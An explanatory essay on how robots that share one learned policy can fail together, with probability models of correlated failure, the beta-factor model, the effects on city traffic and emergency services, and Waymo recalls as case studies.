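# Correlated Failure in Robot Fleets That Share One Learned Policy

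## What robots share when they run the same policy

A growing number of robots are controlled by a trained neural network instead of step-by-step instructions from a programmer. Roboticists call such a network a policy. It turns what the robot senses, and any instruction it is given, into actions. A company that sells ten thousand robots of one model will normally give them all the same policy, partly because that costs less and partly because experience from each robot can then improve all the others. But if the policy has a flaw, all ten thousand robots have it. Failures that would otherwise be unrelated can then have the same cause, and occasionally happen at the same time. Plant pathologists first saw this problem in crops, and computer security researchers later saw it in ordinary software. For robots, much of it is still inference, because nobody has yet reported a policy for handling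 objects that runs on millions of machines.

### Policies, weights and checkpoints

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction as input and outputs robot movements. For example, the owner of a two-armed household robot that empties a dishwasher might tell it to "put the glasses on the shelf". The robot's cameras take a new picture of the kitchen several times a second. The policy converts the picture and the instruction into long lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a short list of numbers that the motors carry out as a small movement of the arms. It repeats this calculation for each new picture.

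The multipliers in that arithmetic are the weights, often billions of them. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them, typically over many passes through recordings of people doing the task, until the network's output is close to what the people did. Nobody writes a rule for handling glasses. Any skill the robot has with them is spread so widely across the weights that an engineer cannot open the file and find the part responsible. Gaps are just as hard to find. If the recordings contained hardly any glass shelves with low sun shining through them, the network may misjudge where such a shelf ends, and an engineer could not discover this by reading the code.

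A checkpoint is a file containing one saved set of weights. To update its fleet, which is all the robots that get their software from it, the maker trains a new checkpoint, tests it and puts it on a server. Each robot downloads the checkpoint over the internet, checks that it came from the maker, replaces the old file and restarts. After this over-the-air update, the whole fleet can be running weights that no home robot had the day before.

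Robots that run the same policy use exact copies of the same checkpoint, whereas even gearboxes from the same production line wear slightly differently. Given the same input, the robots would all produce the same output, or the same probability of each output if the policy uses random numbers to generate movements. Their behavior can still differ because of that randomness, and because each robot works in its own kitchen and has different smudges on its lens.

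### Levels of sharing

Robots share a policy most closely when they run identical weights, and the robots themselves no longer have to be identical. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA, in July 2026. It controls full humanoids and other two-armed robots, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a single checkpoint controlled both the humanoid Apollo 2, with two different makes of hand, and the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with a simple gripper. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the successor, released in November, as able to control any type of robot, from tabletop arms to humanoids.

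*AIRoA-0* (2026) shows how robots with different bodies can share a policy. Its policy gets images only from cameras on the robot's wrists and defines the robot's state and actions at the grippers, so its calculations don't refer to the arm. For each task, four different robots fitted with the same grippers and cameras (a two-armed Franka, a humanoid, an open-source two-armed robot and a pair of industrial arms) ran the same weights without retraining or adjustment. Neighbours who buy different brands of household robot may therefore still have the same policy. Their robots would presumably share any flaw in how the network reads wrist-camera images, but might not share a flaw that appears only with a certain arm length.

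At the next level down, several policies are built from a common backbone, a large pretrained model. Each maker fine-tunes the backbone by training it further on its own examples, so the policies end up with different weights. Parada reports that the version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs on the robot's own computer adapts to a new two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This further training changes behaviour a good deal. According to figures that gmagazine gives from the model's documentation, success on one small arm, the SO101, rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the model received more data for it. But 200 examples of stacking plates contain little about sunlight on glass, so how the fine-tuned policy responds to it probably depends on the backbone.

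Policies can also share only their training data. Recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive, and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks and policy for AI that acts in the physical world, points to open datasets as one way developers are easing the shortage. Two companies might design and train their networks separately but use the same public recordings. The networks' weights would be entirely different, but neither network would have been trained on images of the sunlit shelf. Only an experiment can show whether the two would fail on the same pictures.

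Robots with different policies can still fail together if they rely on the same cloud service. In some robots, a policy moves the arms while a larger planning model decides the order of the steps, such as glasses before pans, and checks when each one is done. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model of this kind, which Google offers to any developer over the internet. Household robots from three makers, with unrelated policies, could all depend on it. If the service went down, or if a new version of the planner were worse at noticing children, all three brands would be affected at once.

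Finally, robots may share fallback rules, which determine what a robot does when its normal operation fails. The most common rule is to stop in place. Manufacturers that share no weights, data or cloud provider may still choose this rule independently, because it is simple and usually sensible. It is less sensible when a household robot is holding a pan of hot oil. If the internet connection fails across a whole district, every robot there that needs the connection will apply the rule within the same minute.

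These levels are ordered from most to least overlap in the policy, not by danger. Robots can share a cloud service without sharing any weights, but a failure of that service could stop many of them at once far more easily than a quirk in their vision could.

### How many machines share software today

Fleets of robots that handle objects are small or of unpublished size, so examples of large fleets have to come from cars. Google DeepMind limited the VLA in its July release to early-access partners. The success rates that gmagazine lists for its single shared checkpoint range from 32% with a dustpan to 92% for unscrewing a light bulb. Tesla intends to build its humanoid robot Optimus in large numbers, but in autumn 2026 it was only producing the first production-quality units.

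Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). These numbers are approximate because they come from people familiar with the plans (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

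A robotaxi's software is only partly a learned policy. Neural networks recognise pedestrians and predict where other cars will go, but the vehicle also relies on detailed maps, checks that engineers wrote by hand, and remote staff who help when it gets stuck. A fault in any of these can affect the whole fleet even when nothing is wrong with the networks' weights. So when many robotaxis fail together, the incident is good evidence about the dangers of shared software and procedures, but it may not be evidence about shared weights.

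Driver assistance reaches far more vehicles. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on Tesla's quarterly results, gives 1.74 million active users at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier and over four hundred times the size of Waymo's fleet. The figure includes monthly subscribers and people who bought the feature outright, but not free trials. Because it counts customers, it is only an upper guide to how many cars run any one checkpoint at a given time. These cars also have a safeguard that a driverless fleet lacks, because each has its own human driver. Those drivers learned to drive separately and will not all make the same mistake.

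### Correlated, repeated and simultaneous failure

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. If each of two household robots breaks a glass on one day in a hundred, and the breakages are independent, both will break one on the same day about once in 10,000 days (1/100 × 1/100). If this happens once in 500 days instead, the failures are correlated, and on a day when one robot breaks a glass, the chance that the other does too is 20% rather than 1%. In general, failures A and B are positively correlated when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). This definition applies whatever the cause, so two robots with entirely different policies will have correlated failures if they are on the same street and the power goes out.

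Shared weights raise concerns about two kinds of failure. In a repeated failure, the same flaw causes separate incidents on different robots at different times. In the sunlit shelf example, one robot drops a glass in Lyon in November and another drops one in Leeds in January. The trigger, which is the input or condition that makes the hidden flaw produce a failure, appears in different kitchens at different times depending on the weather and the furniture. In a simultaneous failure, many robots fail at once because they encounter the same trigger at the same time. For example, if a sentence in a television advertisement happened to make the policy drop whatever the gripper was holding, every robot within earshot would do so in the same second.

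The same checkpoint could contain both flaws, but they differ in how the trigger reaches the robots. After the third broken glass, the maker of the household robot may spot the pattern and return the fleet to an earlier checkpoint (a rollback), but the advertisement leaves no time for that. Some cases fall in between, such as an hour of low sun that reaches every west-facing kitchen in a city.

Repeated failures can look independent to someone who already knows about the flaw, because the sunlight that triggers a failure in Lyon does not affect the sunlight in Leeds. The failures are correlated for a maker, insurer or regulator who does not yet know whether the flaw exists. Either every robot in the fleet has it or none does, so the fleet may break thousands of glasses or only a handful.

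### Monoculture, from crops to algorithms

A population with this weakness is usually called a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, often a single variety, over a wide area. A pathogen that can infect one plant can then infect nearly all of them, as happened to American corn in 1970. Computer security researchers borrowed the word for networks in which most machines run the same software, so an attack that works on one works on the rest. It was later applied to algorithms that make decisions about people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) traces this history in its introduction, then proves a result that the farming comparison doesn't suggest. When several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

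In one hiring model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose the algorithm ranks A first and C second, while one firm's evaluator ranks B first. If that firm uses its evaluator and the other uses the algorithm, they hire A and B. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C, which is a worse result for the two firms together if B is actually better than C.

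The theorem generalizes this under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms would make better hires in total if both kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

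The loss in this model comes from the quality of ordinary decisions, not from a blight or attack, so it is a different problem from a fleet of robots that all fail on a rare trigger. A nearly perfect algorithm would not cause the loss, because it would find the two best candidates. The loss also depends on the fact that two firms cannot hire the same person, and household robots do not compete for the same glass. The theorem therefore does not apply to most robots, although something like it might apply to robotaxis that all choose the same detour. The warning that still applies to robots is that each buyer can be right to choose the most accurate system while the buyers as a group end up worse off.

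### Who has raised the concern for robots

There is little explicit discussion of shared weights in robots. The clearest statement is in a 2026 forum post that surveys open problems in physical AI safety. Its writers argue that robots can endanger people collectively in two ways. Robots can interfere with one another through their surroundings, as when one shifts a load and another trips over it. They can also share weights, so that one rare condition causes the same mistake in every robot that meets it, even if the robots never interact. The writers call decorrelation, by which they mean ensuring that many robots do not share one blind spot, "a safety property with almost no literature".

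That is a judgement, not the result of a systematic search, and the post describes its own pages on groups of robots as the most speculative part. It also overstates the risk when it says that a fleet with a single policy "fails the same way at the same moment". Sharing weights is enough to make robots fail the same way, but they fail at the same moment only if a trigger reaches them together. Many triggers, like the sunlit shelf, do not.

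The survey by Perlo and colleagues supports the complaint about the literature. They sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, but do not list the failure of many robots through a shared flaw. Two passages come close. The first, an example of accidental harm, describes a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. This is a failure of interaction, and it could happen to robots with different policies. The second mentions that Chinese officials have announced rules for over-the-air updates to autonomous vehicles, because an update can conceal a defect or introduce a bug. A faulty update is the most direct route to a fleet-wide flaw, but Perlo and colleagues do not discuss how many vehicles would receive it at once.

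## How correlation changes the size of a bad day

When a million robots run the same policy, their failures may bunch together, so that a day with thousands of failures follows months with few, even though each robot is no more likely to fail. Fairly simple probability gives the size of this effect, but most of the inputs for a real fleet are guesses.

### Same average, wider spread

Suppose a fleet has N robots and each has a probability p of failing on any given day. Each robot adds p to the expected number of failures that day, even when failures are correlated, so the expected total is Np. A million robots that each fail on one day in a thousand will average 1,000 failures a day, whether they fail independently or all together.

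The spread around that average does depend on how the failures are related. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. For one robot the variance is p(1 − p). The fleet's variance is the sum of the variances of all N robots plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. The covariance is the probability that both robots fail minus p², which is what that probability would be if they failed independently. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) gives the correlation r, which is 0 for independent robots and 1 for robots that always fail together. In the earlier example, two robots each break a glass on one day in 100 and both do so on one day in 500, so r is (0.002 − 0.0001)/0.0099, or about 0.19.

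If every pair has the same r, the variance of the number of failures is

Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For independent robots the square bracket equals 1, and the number of daily failures among the million robots has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. At r = 0.01 the bracket is about 10,000, and the standard deviation rises to about 3,160. Since the number of failures can't go below zero, a standard deviation three times the average means that most days have fewer failures than average and a few have far more. Nobody would notice this by watching two robots, because at r = 0.01 a given pair would both fail on the same day only about once in 250 years.

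Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, and usually use it for studies that recruit people in groups. Students in the same seminar resemble one another, so each student adds less information to a trial that assigns whole seminars to a teaching method. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the factor by which such a trial must be larger as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the size of each group and ρ the correlation within it, and puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20. A ρ of 0.01 gives a factor of only 1.19 for seminars of 20 students, but about 10,000 for a group of a million robots. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. For a fleet, the group is all the robots on one day, so r is the share of the variation in failures that comes from differences between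 days.

Dividing N by the same bracket gives the effective number of independent robots, N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. An independent fleet of that size would have the same day-to-day variation in its failing share. At r = 0.01, the effective number is about 50 for a fleet of 100, about 98 for a fleet of 4,000 and about 100 for a fleet of a million. It can never exceed 1/r, so an insurer would get no more averaging from a million of these robots than from 100 independent ones.

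Nobody appears to have published a value of r for a robot fleet. It can be high even when different people built the systems. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of such models for forecasting COVID-19 cases.

Even if r were known, it would not determine how many robots fail on the worst day. Each fleet in this table has a million robots, an average of 1,000 failures a day and an r of about 0.01.

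| How often a bad day comes | Failures on a bad day | Failures on other days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 100,000 | about 900 |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | about 990 |

Three years of records would probably contain about 110 bad days for the fleet in the top row, one for the fleet in the middle row and none for the fleet in the bottom row. The operator of the bottom fleet would see ordinary, apparently independent failures and could easily conclude that r was zero. Saying more about the worst day requires a model of how a flaw and its trigger reach the robots.

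### A flaw that someone has to notice

Suppose a hidden flaw of the sunlit shelf kind makes each robot fail every time it meets the trigger, which happens e times a day on average. A fleet of N robots then has Ne incidents a day. If the maker needs k incidents to recognise that they have one cause, and then L more days to stop them by rollback or some other means, the expected total is about k + NeL, with k incidents before recognition and NeL during the delay.

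Let e be 0.00001, which means a single robot would meet the trigger about once in 270 years. Let k be 5 and L be 14 days. The smaller fleet in the table is about the size of Waymo's.

| | 4,000 robots | 1,000,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per day | 0.04 | 10 |
| Time until the fifth incident | 125 days | half a day |
| Incidents during the 14-day delay | 0.56 | 140 |
| Expected total | 5.6 | 145 |
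| Chance that a given robot is involved | about 1 in 700 | about 1 in 7,000 |

Both fleets need 500,000 robot-days of experience to find the flaw, and the large one collects it 250 times as fast. It then has far more accidents during the delay. But a household in the large fleet is about ten times less likely to have the accident (bottom row), because other households' accidents expose the flaw sooner. A regulator will probably care more about total harm than a buyer does.

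The two terms of the formula are equal when N = k/(eL), which for these numbers is about 36,000 robots. In a smaller fleet, most incidents happen before anyone recognises the flaw, so better incident reporting helps most. In a larger fleet, most happen during the delay that follows. For the fleet of a million robots, recognising the flaw after one incident instead of five would prevent four incidents, while halving the delay would prevent 70.

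The formula probably makes the large fleet look better than it is, because it uses the same k for both fleets. If a million robots also break thousands of glasses a day for unrelated reasons, five breakages in low sun will not stand out, and k may have to be in the hundreds. The formula also assumes that owners report every incident and that the trigger occurs at a steady rate, which is not true of sunlight.

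Waymo's recalls give some idea of real values for k and L, although they concern a whole driving system, not just a learned policy. In one, the vehicles gave more weight to getting out of other traffic's way than to staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), lists 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and records that Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and NHTSA had opened an evaluation on 17 October, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. If recognition dates from that evaluation, L was about a month. The 12 citations amount to one per 13,000 vehicle-days, roughly eight times the e in the worked example. The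 true rate was presumably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

The delay may have lasted longer than a month. The NTSB is also investigating incidents between Waymo vehicles and school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, after the update. If the same flaw caused them, the delay lasted nearly three months. L ends when the failures stop, and a maker can misjudge when that happens.

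At the other extreme, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, as ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports. The flaw, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was that on faster roads a vehicle "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane it had detected. NHTSA reports that all affected vehicles had an interim update by the same date, so L was close to zero. The update tightened the weather limits on where the vehicles could operate and changed their maps while Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy. An operator that can keep its robots away from the trigger doesn't have to wait for a new checkpoint. The maker of the household robot could likewise stop the fleet from handling glasses for a while.

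### A trigger that reaches many robots together

Neither k nor L limits the damage when the trigger reaches many robots at once. If the television advertisement that makes robots drop things reaches a fraction s of the fleet, Ns robots drop what they are holding before anyone can respond. With s = 0.01, that is 40 robots in the fleet of 4,000 and 10,000 in the fleet of a million. In the larger fleet, a trigger that reached only one robot in 7,000 would do as much damage in a second as the hidden flaw did in two weeks.

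Adding robots also does not lower the chance that a given robot is involved, which stays at s because nobody learns from the first failure in time to prevent the rest. The operator can still shorten the episode and prevent the next one. To reduce the number that fail the first time, the operator needs a safeguard already in place, such as a separate safety layer or a fleet in which not every robot has the flaw.

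### Four policies instead of one

Suppose a fleet operator divides its robots equally among four policies, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. The expected share of the fleet affected is still 5%, since each quarter of the fleet has a 5% chance of being affected. But the distribution around that average is very different from that of a fleet sharing one policy.

| Share of the fleet affected | One policy | Four policies |
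|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 81.5% |
| A quarter | – | 17.1% |
| Half | – | 1.4% |
| Three quarters | – | 0.05% |
| All | 5% | 0.0006% |

With four independent policies instead of one, the chance that every robot is affected falls from 5% to 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. But the chance that at least one policy is flawed rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and the operator has to train, test and maintain four policies. If the testing budget is fixed, each policy will get less testing, and its chance of having a flaw may rise above 5%.

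Almost all of the benefit in the bottom row depends on the policies failing independently. That is the assumption most likely to be false, because teams that build policies use the same public recordings and often the same backbone.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have dealt with shared causes of failure for decades, because they use backup parts to make systems safe. If a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails independently one time in a thousand when needed, both will fail together one time in a million. But if a technician fitted the same wrong seal to both, they could fail together more often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

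The beta-factor model handles it with one extra number. A fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike all the components together, and the remaining 1 − β are independent. If each pump fails with a small probability p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 0.1, the result is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent pumps. The squared term contributes less than 1% of the total.

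The same correction makes the four-policy result much worse. Suppose that a tenth of the 5% comes from something the policies share, such as a gap in the recordings that all four learned from. The probability that all four are flawed is then about 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. This is 800 times the 6 in a million, though still a tenth of the probability for a single policy. Even a β of 1 in 8,000 would double the 6 in a million. So multiplying four small probabilities together is not convincing without evidence about what the policies have in common.

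Estimating β is the hard part of using the β-factor model. According to Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, the model originated in the nuclear industry in 1974 and is now the most widely adopted of its kind in nuclear power, railways and process plants. Engineers who lack failure data commonly follow the international functional safety standard IEC 61508. They answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes of failure, add up the scores and convert the total into a β. The questions reflect the technology available when experts wrote them, and a 2024 revision of part of the standard did not change this method. Govardhan Rao mentions AI as one of the technologies the method now needs to address.

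Govardhan Rao and colleagues compared the checklist with past railway safety events and found that most common-cause failures came from operations, whereas the standard emphasizes design. If robot fleets are similar, an assessor who checks only whether two policies have different architectures will miss the update server and maintenance routine they share.

The model also fits a fleet less well than it fits a pair of pumps. It assumes that a common cause makes every component fail, whereas a trigger usually affects only some of the robots. When failures are rare, β nearly equals r, so using β = 0.01 for a million robots assumes the bottom row of the earlier table, in which all of them fail on one day in 100,000. The binomial failure rate model, which Govardhan Rao also describes, suits fleets better. It assumes occasional shocks, each of which makes any given component fail with a fixed probability,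 similar to the fraction s. Another difference is that pumps are spares for one another, so what matters is whether all of them fail. Household robots in separate homes can't fill in for one another, so the number that fail and the harm they do matter more.

### When harm grows faster than failures

If harms add up, the worst case needs no special attention. Two hundred broken glasses cost ten times as much as twenty, whether the robots break them in one day or over a year. The expected cost depends only on the expected number of failures, which correlation doesn't change. A small maker might still go bankrupt if all the claims arrive in one week, but the households as a group are no worse off.

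Harm can grow faster than the number of failures when the failed robots need the same crews. Suppose a city's crews can clear 20 stalled robotaxis an hour. If 20 stall at once, they wait half an hour on average, for a total of 10 vehicle-hours of blocked road. If 200 stall at once, they wait five hours on average, for a total of 1,000 vehicle-hours. The obstruction is a hundred times as large because ten times as many vehicles wait ten times as long on average. If the same 200 stalls happened 20 at a time on ten separate days, the total would be only 100 vehicle-hours.

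On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. This takes a few seconds when staff are free, but a car left waiting longer can block a junction. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed the replies and added to the congestion. Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

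Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the blackout, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing on the outage. That would be half of all the vehicles in the school-bus recall, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

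Emergency responders also struggled to get help from Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one emergency crew waited 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so crews might have had to free one before they could move another. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders can't work out how many simultaneous requests it could have handled.

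Roads have a similar limit. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated a multi-lane road on which many cars stop abruptly at the same moment. They had hackers in mind, but any other cause of the stops would affect traffic the same way. The remaining cars either kept moving at a much lower rate or stopped completely, with few results in between.

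Their explanation is that a two-lane road is blocked when a stopped car in one lane is so nearly level with a stopped car in the other that nobody can weave between them. A kilometre of road with three stopped cars in each lane has nine possible pairs of cars in opposite lanes, and with six in each lane it has 36. Each pair has about a 2.8% chance of blocking the road, so the chance that at least one does is about 22% with three stopped cars per lane and 64% with six. Twice as many failures therefore make a blocked road nearly three times as likely.

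In the same calculation on a map of Manhattan, emergency services can reach nearly every intersection with up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. At about 13, the street network breaks into separate pieces and access drops sharply. Above 20, almost every street is blocked, so further failures can do little more harm.

Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 30% of Manhattan's midday traffic, according to Physics Magazine's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*. That is far more cars than any robotaxi fleet has today, but serious trouble could start well below that level. In one simulated case, 2,500 disabled cars left the city as a whole connected but blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The geometric calculation also ignores the queues behind stopped cars. A follow-up study, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*,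 suggests that these queues could cause significant slowdowns with fewer cars disabled. In San Francisco, remote staff ran out when far fewer cars had stopped than it would take to block the city's roads.

Whether four policies are better than one depends on how harm grows with the share of the fleet that fails. If harm grows with the square of that share, as in the queue of stalled robotaxis, dividing the fleet among four independent policies cuts the expected harm by about 70%, although the expected number of failures stays the same. If a city can cope until more than half the fleet fails, the division cuts the chance of overwhelming it from 5% to about 1 in 2,000. But if the city can cope with only a tenth of the fleet failing, any one flawed policy is enough to overwhelm it, and the chance rises from 5% to 18.5%. The same increase applies to the chance of a complete shutdown if a regulator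 grounds all the company's robots after the first serious flaw.

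## How one flaw in a policy appears across a fleet

The worked examples above assumed a hidden flaw. In a learned policy, such a flaw often begins as a gap in the training data, and the maker copies it to every robot along with everything useful the network learned.

### From missing data to a fleet-wide mistake

Training reduces the policy's average error over all the recordings. If a situation appears in a share p of the recordings and the policy's error in it is E, it adds p × E to the average. Common situations therefore strongly influence the weights. A situation that makes up a ten-thousandth of the recordings barely changes the average even if the policy handles it badly. If a situation is missing from the recordings, p is zero, so training does nothing to limit the error there.

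In a situation missing from the recordings, the policy extends what it learned from other pictures. This often works. A household robot that has only seen clear glasses will probably put away a green one correctly. But if low sun makes a bright line across the picture, a few centimetres in front of the real edge of a glass shelf, the policy will treat the line as an edge and open the gripper over empty space, because lines like that were always edges in the recordings.

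The arm moves as smoothly as usual while this happens. A policy produces a movement for every picture, and it can't signal that a picture is unfamiliar unless its designers add a way to do so. Some policies also calculate how probable each movement is, but those probabilities come from the same weights and can be just as wrong.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with such a signal, called Sirius-Fleet. A separate network predicts what the cameras will see over the next few steps. The system compares a compressed version of that prediction with clusters of compressed pictures from earlier work, and alerts a person if the nearest cluster is too far away. This might catch the sunlit shelf. But every robot uses the same detector, so if its compression discards the difference between a sunlit shelf and an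 ordinary one, none of the robots will raise an alert.

The maker's own tests may not expose the gap either. The people who chose which kitchens to record may also choose the test kitchens, and if none of them thought of low sun when recording, they could easily overlook it again. The checkpoint then passes, every robot downloads it, and nobody sees the flaw until a robot works in a kitchen with low sun. Expanding into new places makes it more likely that robots will meet conditions nobody tested. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, as still meeting situations for which they have no script.

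When one copy of a policy fails, the failure is much stronger evidence about the other copies than one human driver's mistake is about other drivers. In October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, NHTSA discussed the incident with the company and noted that its cars were covering about two million miles a week. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

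### Why copies fail at different times

Robots that share a flaw rarely fail at the same time, probably mainly because they work in different places and encounter the conditions that trigger it at different times. Differences in wear and calibration also affect when each robot fails. A scratched lens scatters more light, so a robot with one might misjudge a shelf ten minutes before its neighbour with a clean lens does.

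Random sampling can spread failures from the same flaw over weeks, on dates that look haphazard. Suppose the policy picks among possible movements at random, and in low sun it has a 10% chance of picking one that makes the robot drop a glass. If a thousand robots each meet this condition once a day, about 100 of them drop a glass on the first day. About half have dropped at least one after a week, and 96% have after 30 days.

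These differences between robots mostly change when a robot fails, and sometimes whether it fails, but not why. Staggered updates are an exception, because for a while the fleet runs two checkpoints and the flaw may be in only one of them. A robot can also have a fault of its own, such as a lens so scratched that the robot drops plates in ordinary light.

This is inferred from how policies work, not measured, but one of Waymo's recalls is consistent with it. According to NHTSA, the defect on flooded roads affected both the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system, even though the two use different equipment.

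Scattered timing also makes a common cause harder to notice, especially if the arm moves slightly differently before each breakage.

### Updates that make one situation worse

A new checkpoint can be better on average but worse in one situation, because the policy uses the same weights in different situations. Extra training on heavy pans may shift weights the policy also uses to find the edge of a shelf. If few of the new recordings show sunlit glass, training is unlikely to undo the damage.

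Suppose the fleet carries out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 1,000 involve a sunlit glass shelf. The update cuts the failure rate on ordinary tasks from 5% to 3% but raises it on sunlit shelves from 10% to 40%.

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 99,000 ordinary tasks | 4,950 | 2,970 |
| Failures in 1,000 sunlit tasks | 100 | 400 |
| All failures | 5,050 | 3,370 |
| Overall success rate | 94.95% | 96.63% |

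The maker has good reason to release this update, which prevents 1,680 failures a day. But a test of 1,000 typical tasks would include only about ten sunlit shelves, and the robots would fail at perhaps four of them, up from one. The maker could easily overlook that increase when total failures have fallen from about 50 to 34. Whether the update does more good than harm depends on how serious the failures are. It still does slightly more good if dropping a glass is six times as bad as an ordinary failure, but more harm if it is seven times as bad.

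Waymo's school-bus recall is an example of an update that made one situation worse. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's filing, published by NHTSA, this behaviour "only manifested" with that release.

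Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the mechanism in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. The case shows how two parts of a driving system can work acceptably until an update to one changes what the other does. The filing gives no overall success rate before and after the release, so the case does not show that average performance improved.

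### When a fleet trains on its own experience

Many makers want their robots to learn from the work the robots do. Sirius-Fleet collects its robots' recordings in one dataset and uses it to train the next version of the policy they all run. People watch the robots when the system alerts them, and take control if they see trouble. The dataset marks the moments when a person was in control, and the system labels the stretch just before each takeover as a failure.

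A correction can therefore spread quickly. If someone takes over just before a robot in Leeds drops a glass, the next policy can learn from that person's movement. Every robot then benefits, including those that have never operated in low sun. Liu and colleagues report success rates above 95% for robots and human helpers together over three rounds of updates in simulated and real settings, though people had to supervise everything in the first round.

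An error that nobody notices can spread the same way. Suppose a robot leaves a glass slightly over the edge of a cupboard shelf, and it falls an hour later when somebody shuts the door. Nobody took control from the robot, so the dataset contains no failure label, and the next policy may train on that placement as if it were correct. More robots then leave glasses over the edge and produce more recordings of the same mistake.

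The monitor may become less sensitive as well. Sirius-Fleet uses the rate of human intervention to measure how well the robots are doing. As interventions on a task become rarer, a situation has to look stranger before the system requests help. But interventions could also be rare because people overlook the mistake, and the system would then request help less often when it should do so more often. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result. One remedy would be to check a random sample of apparently successful tasks some time later, when a badly placed glass has had time to fall.

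### Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026

Waymo's June recall is the clearest record of one defect appearing on many vehicles. This kind of recall consists of a formal notice to NHTSA and a remedy, and the cars do not have to go to a workshop. Waymo had been offering freeway rides to the public since November 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*).

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such entries occurred there on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operation detected and responded to closures.

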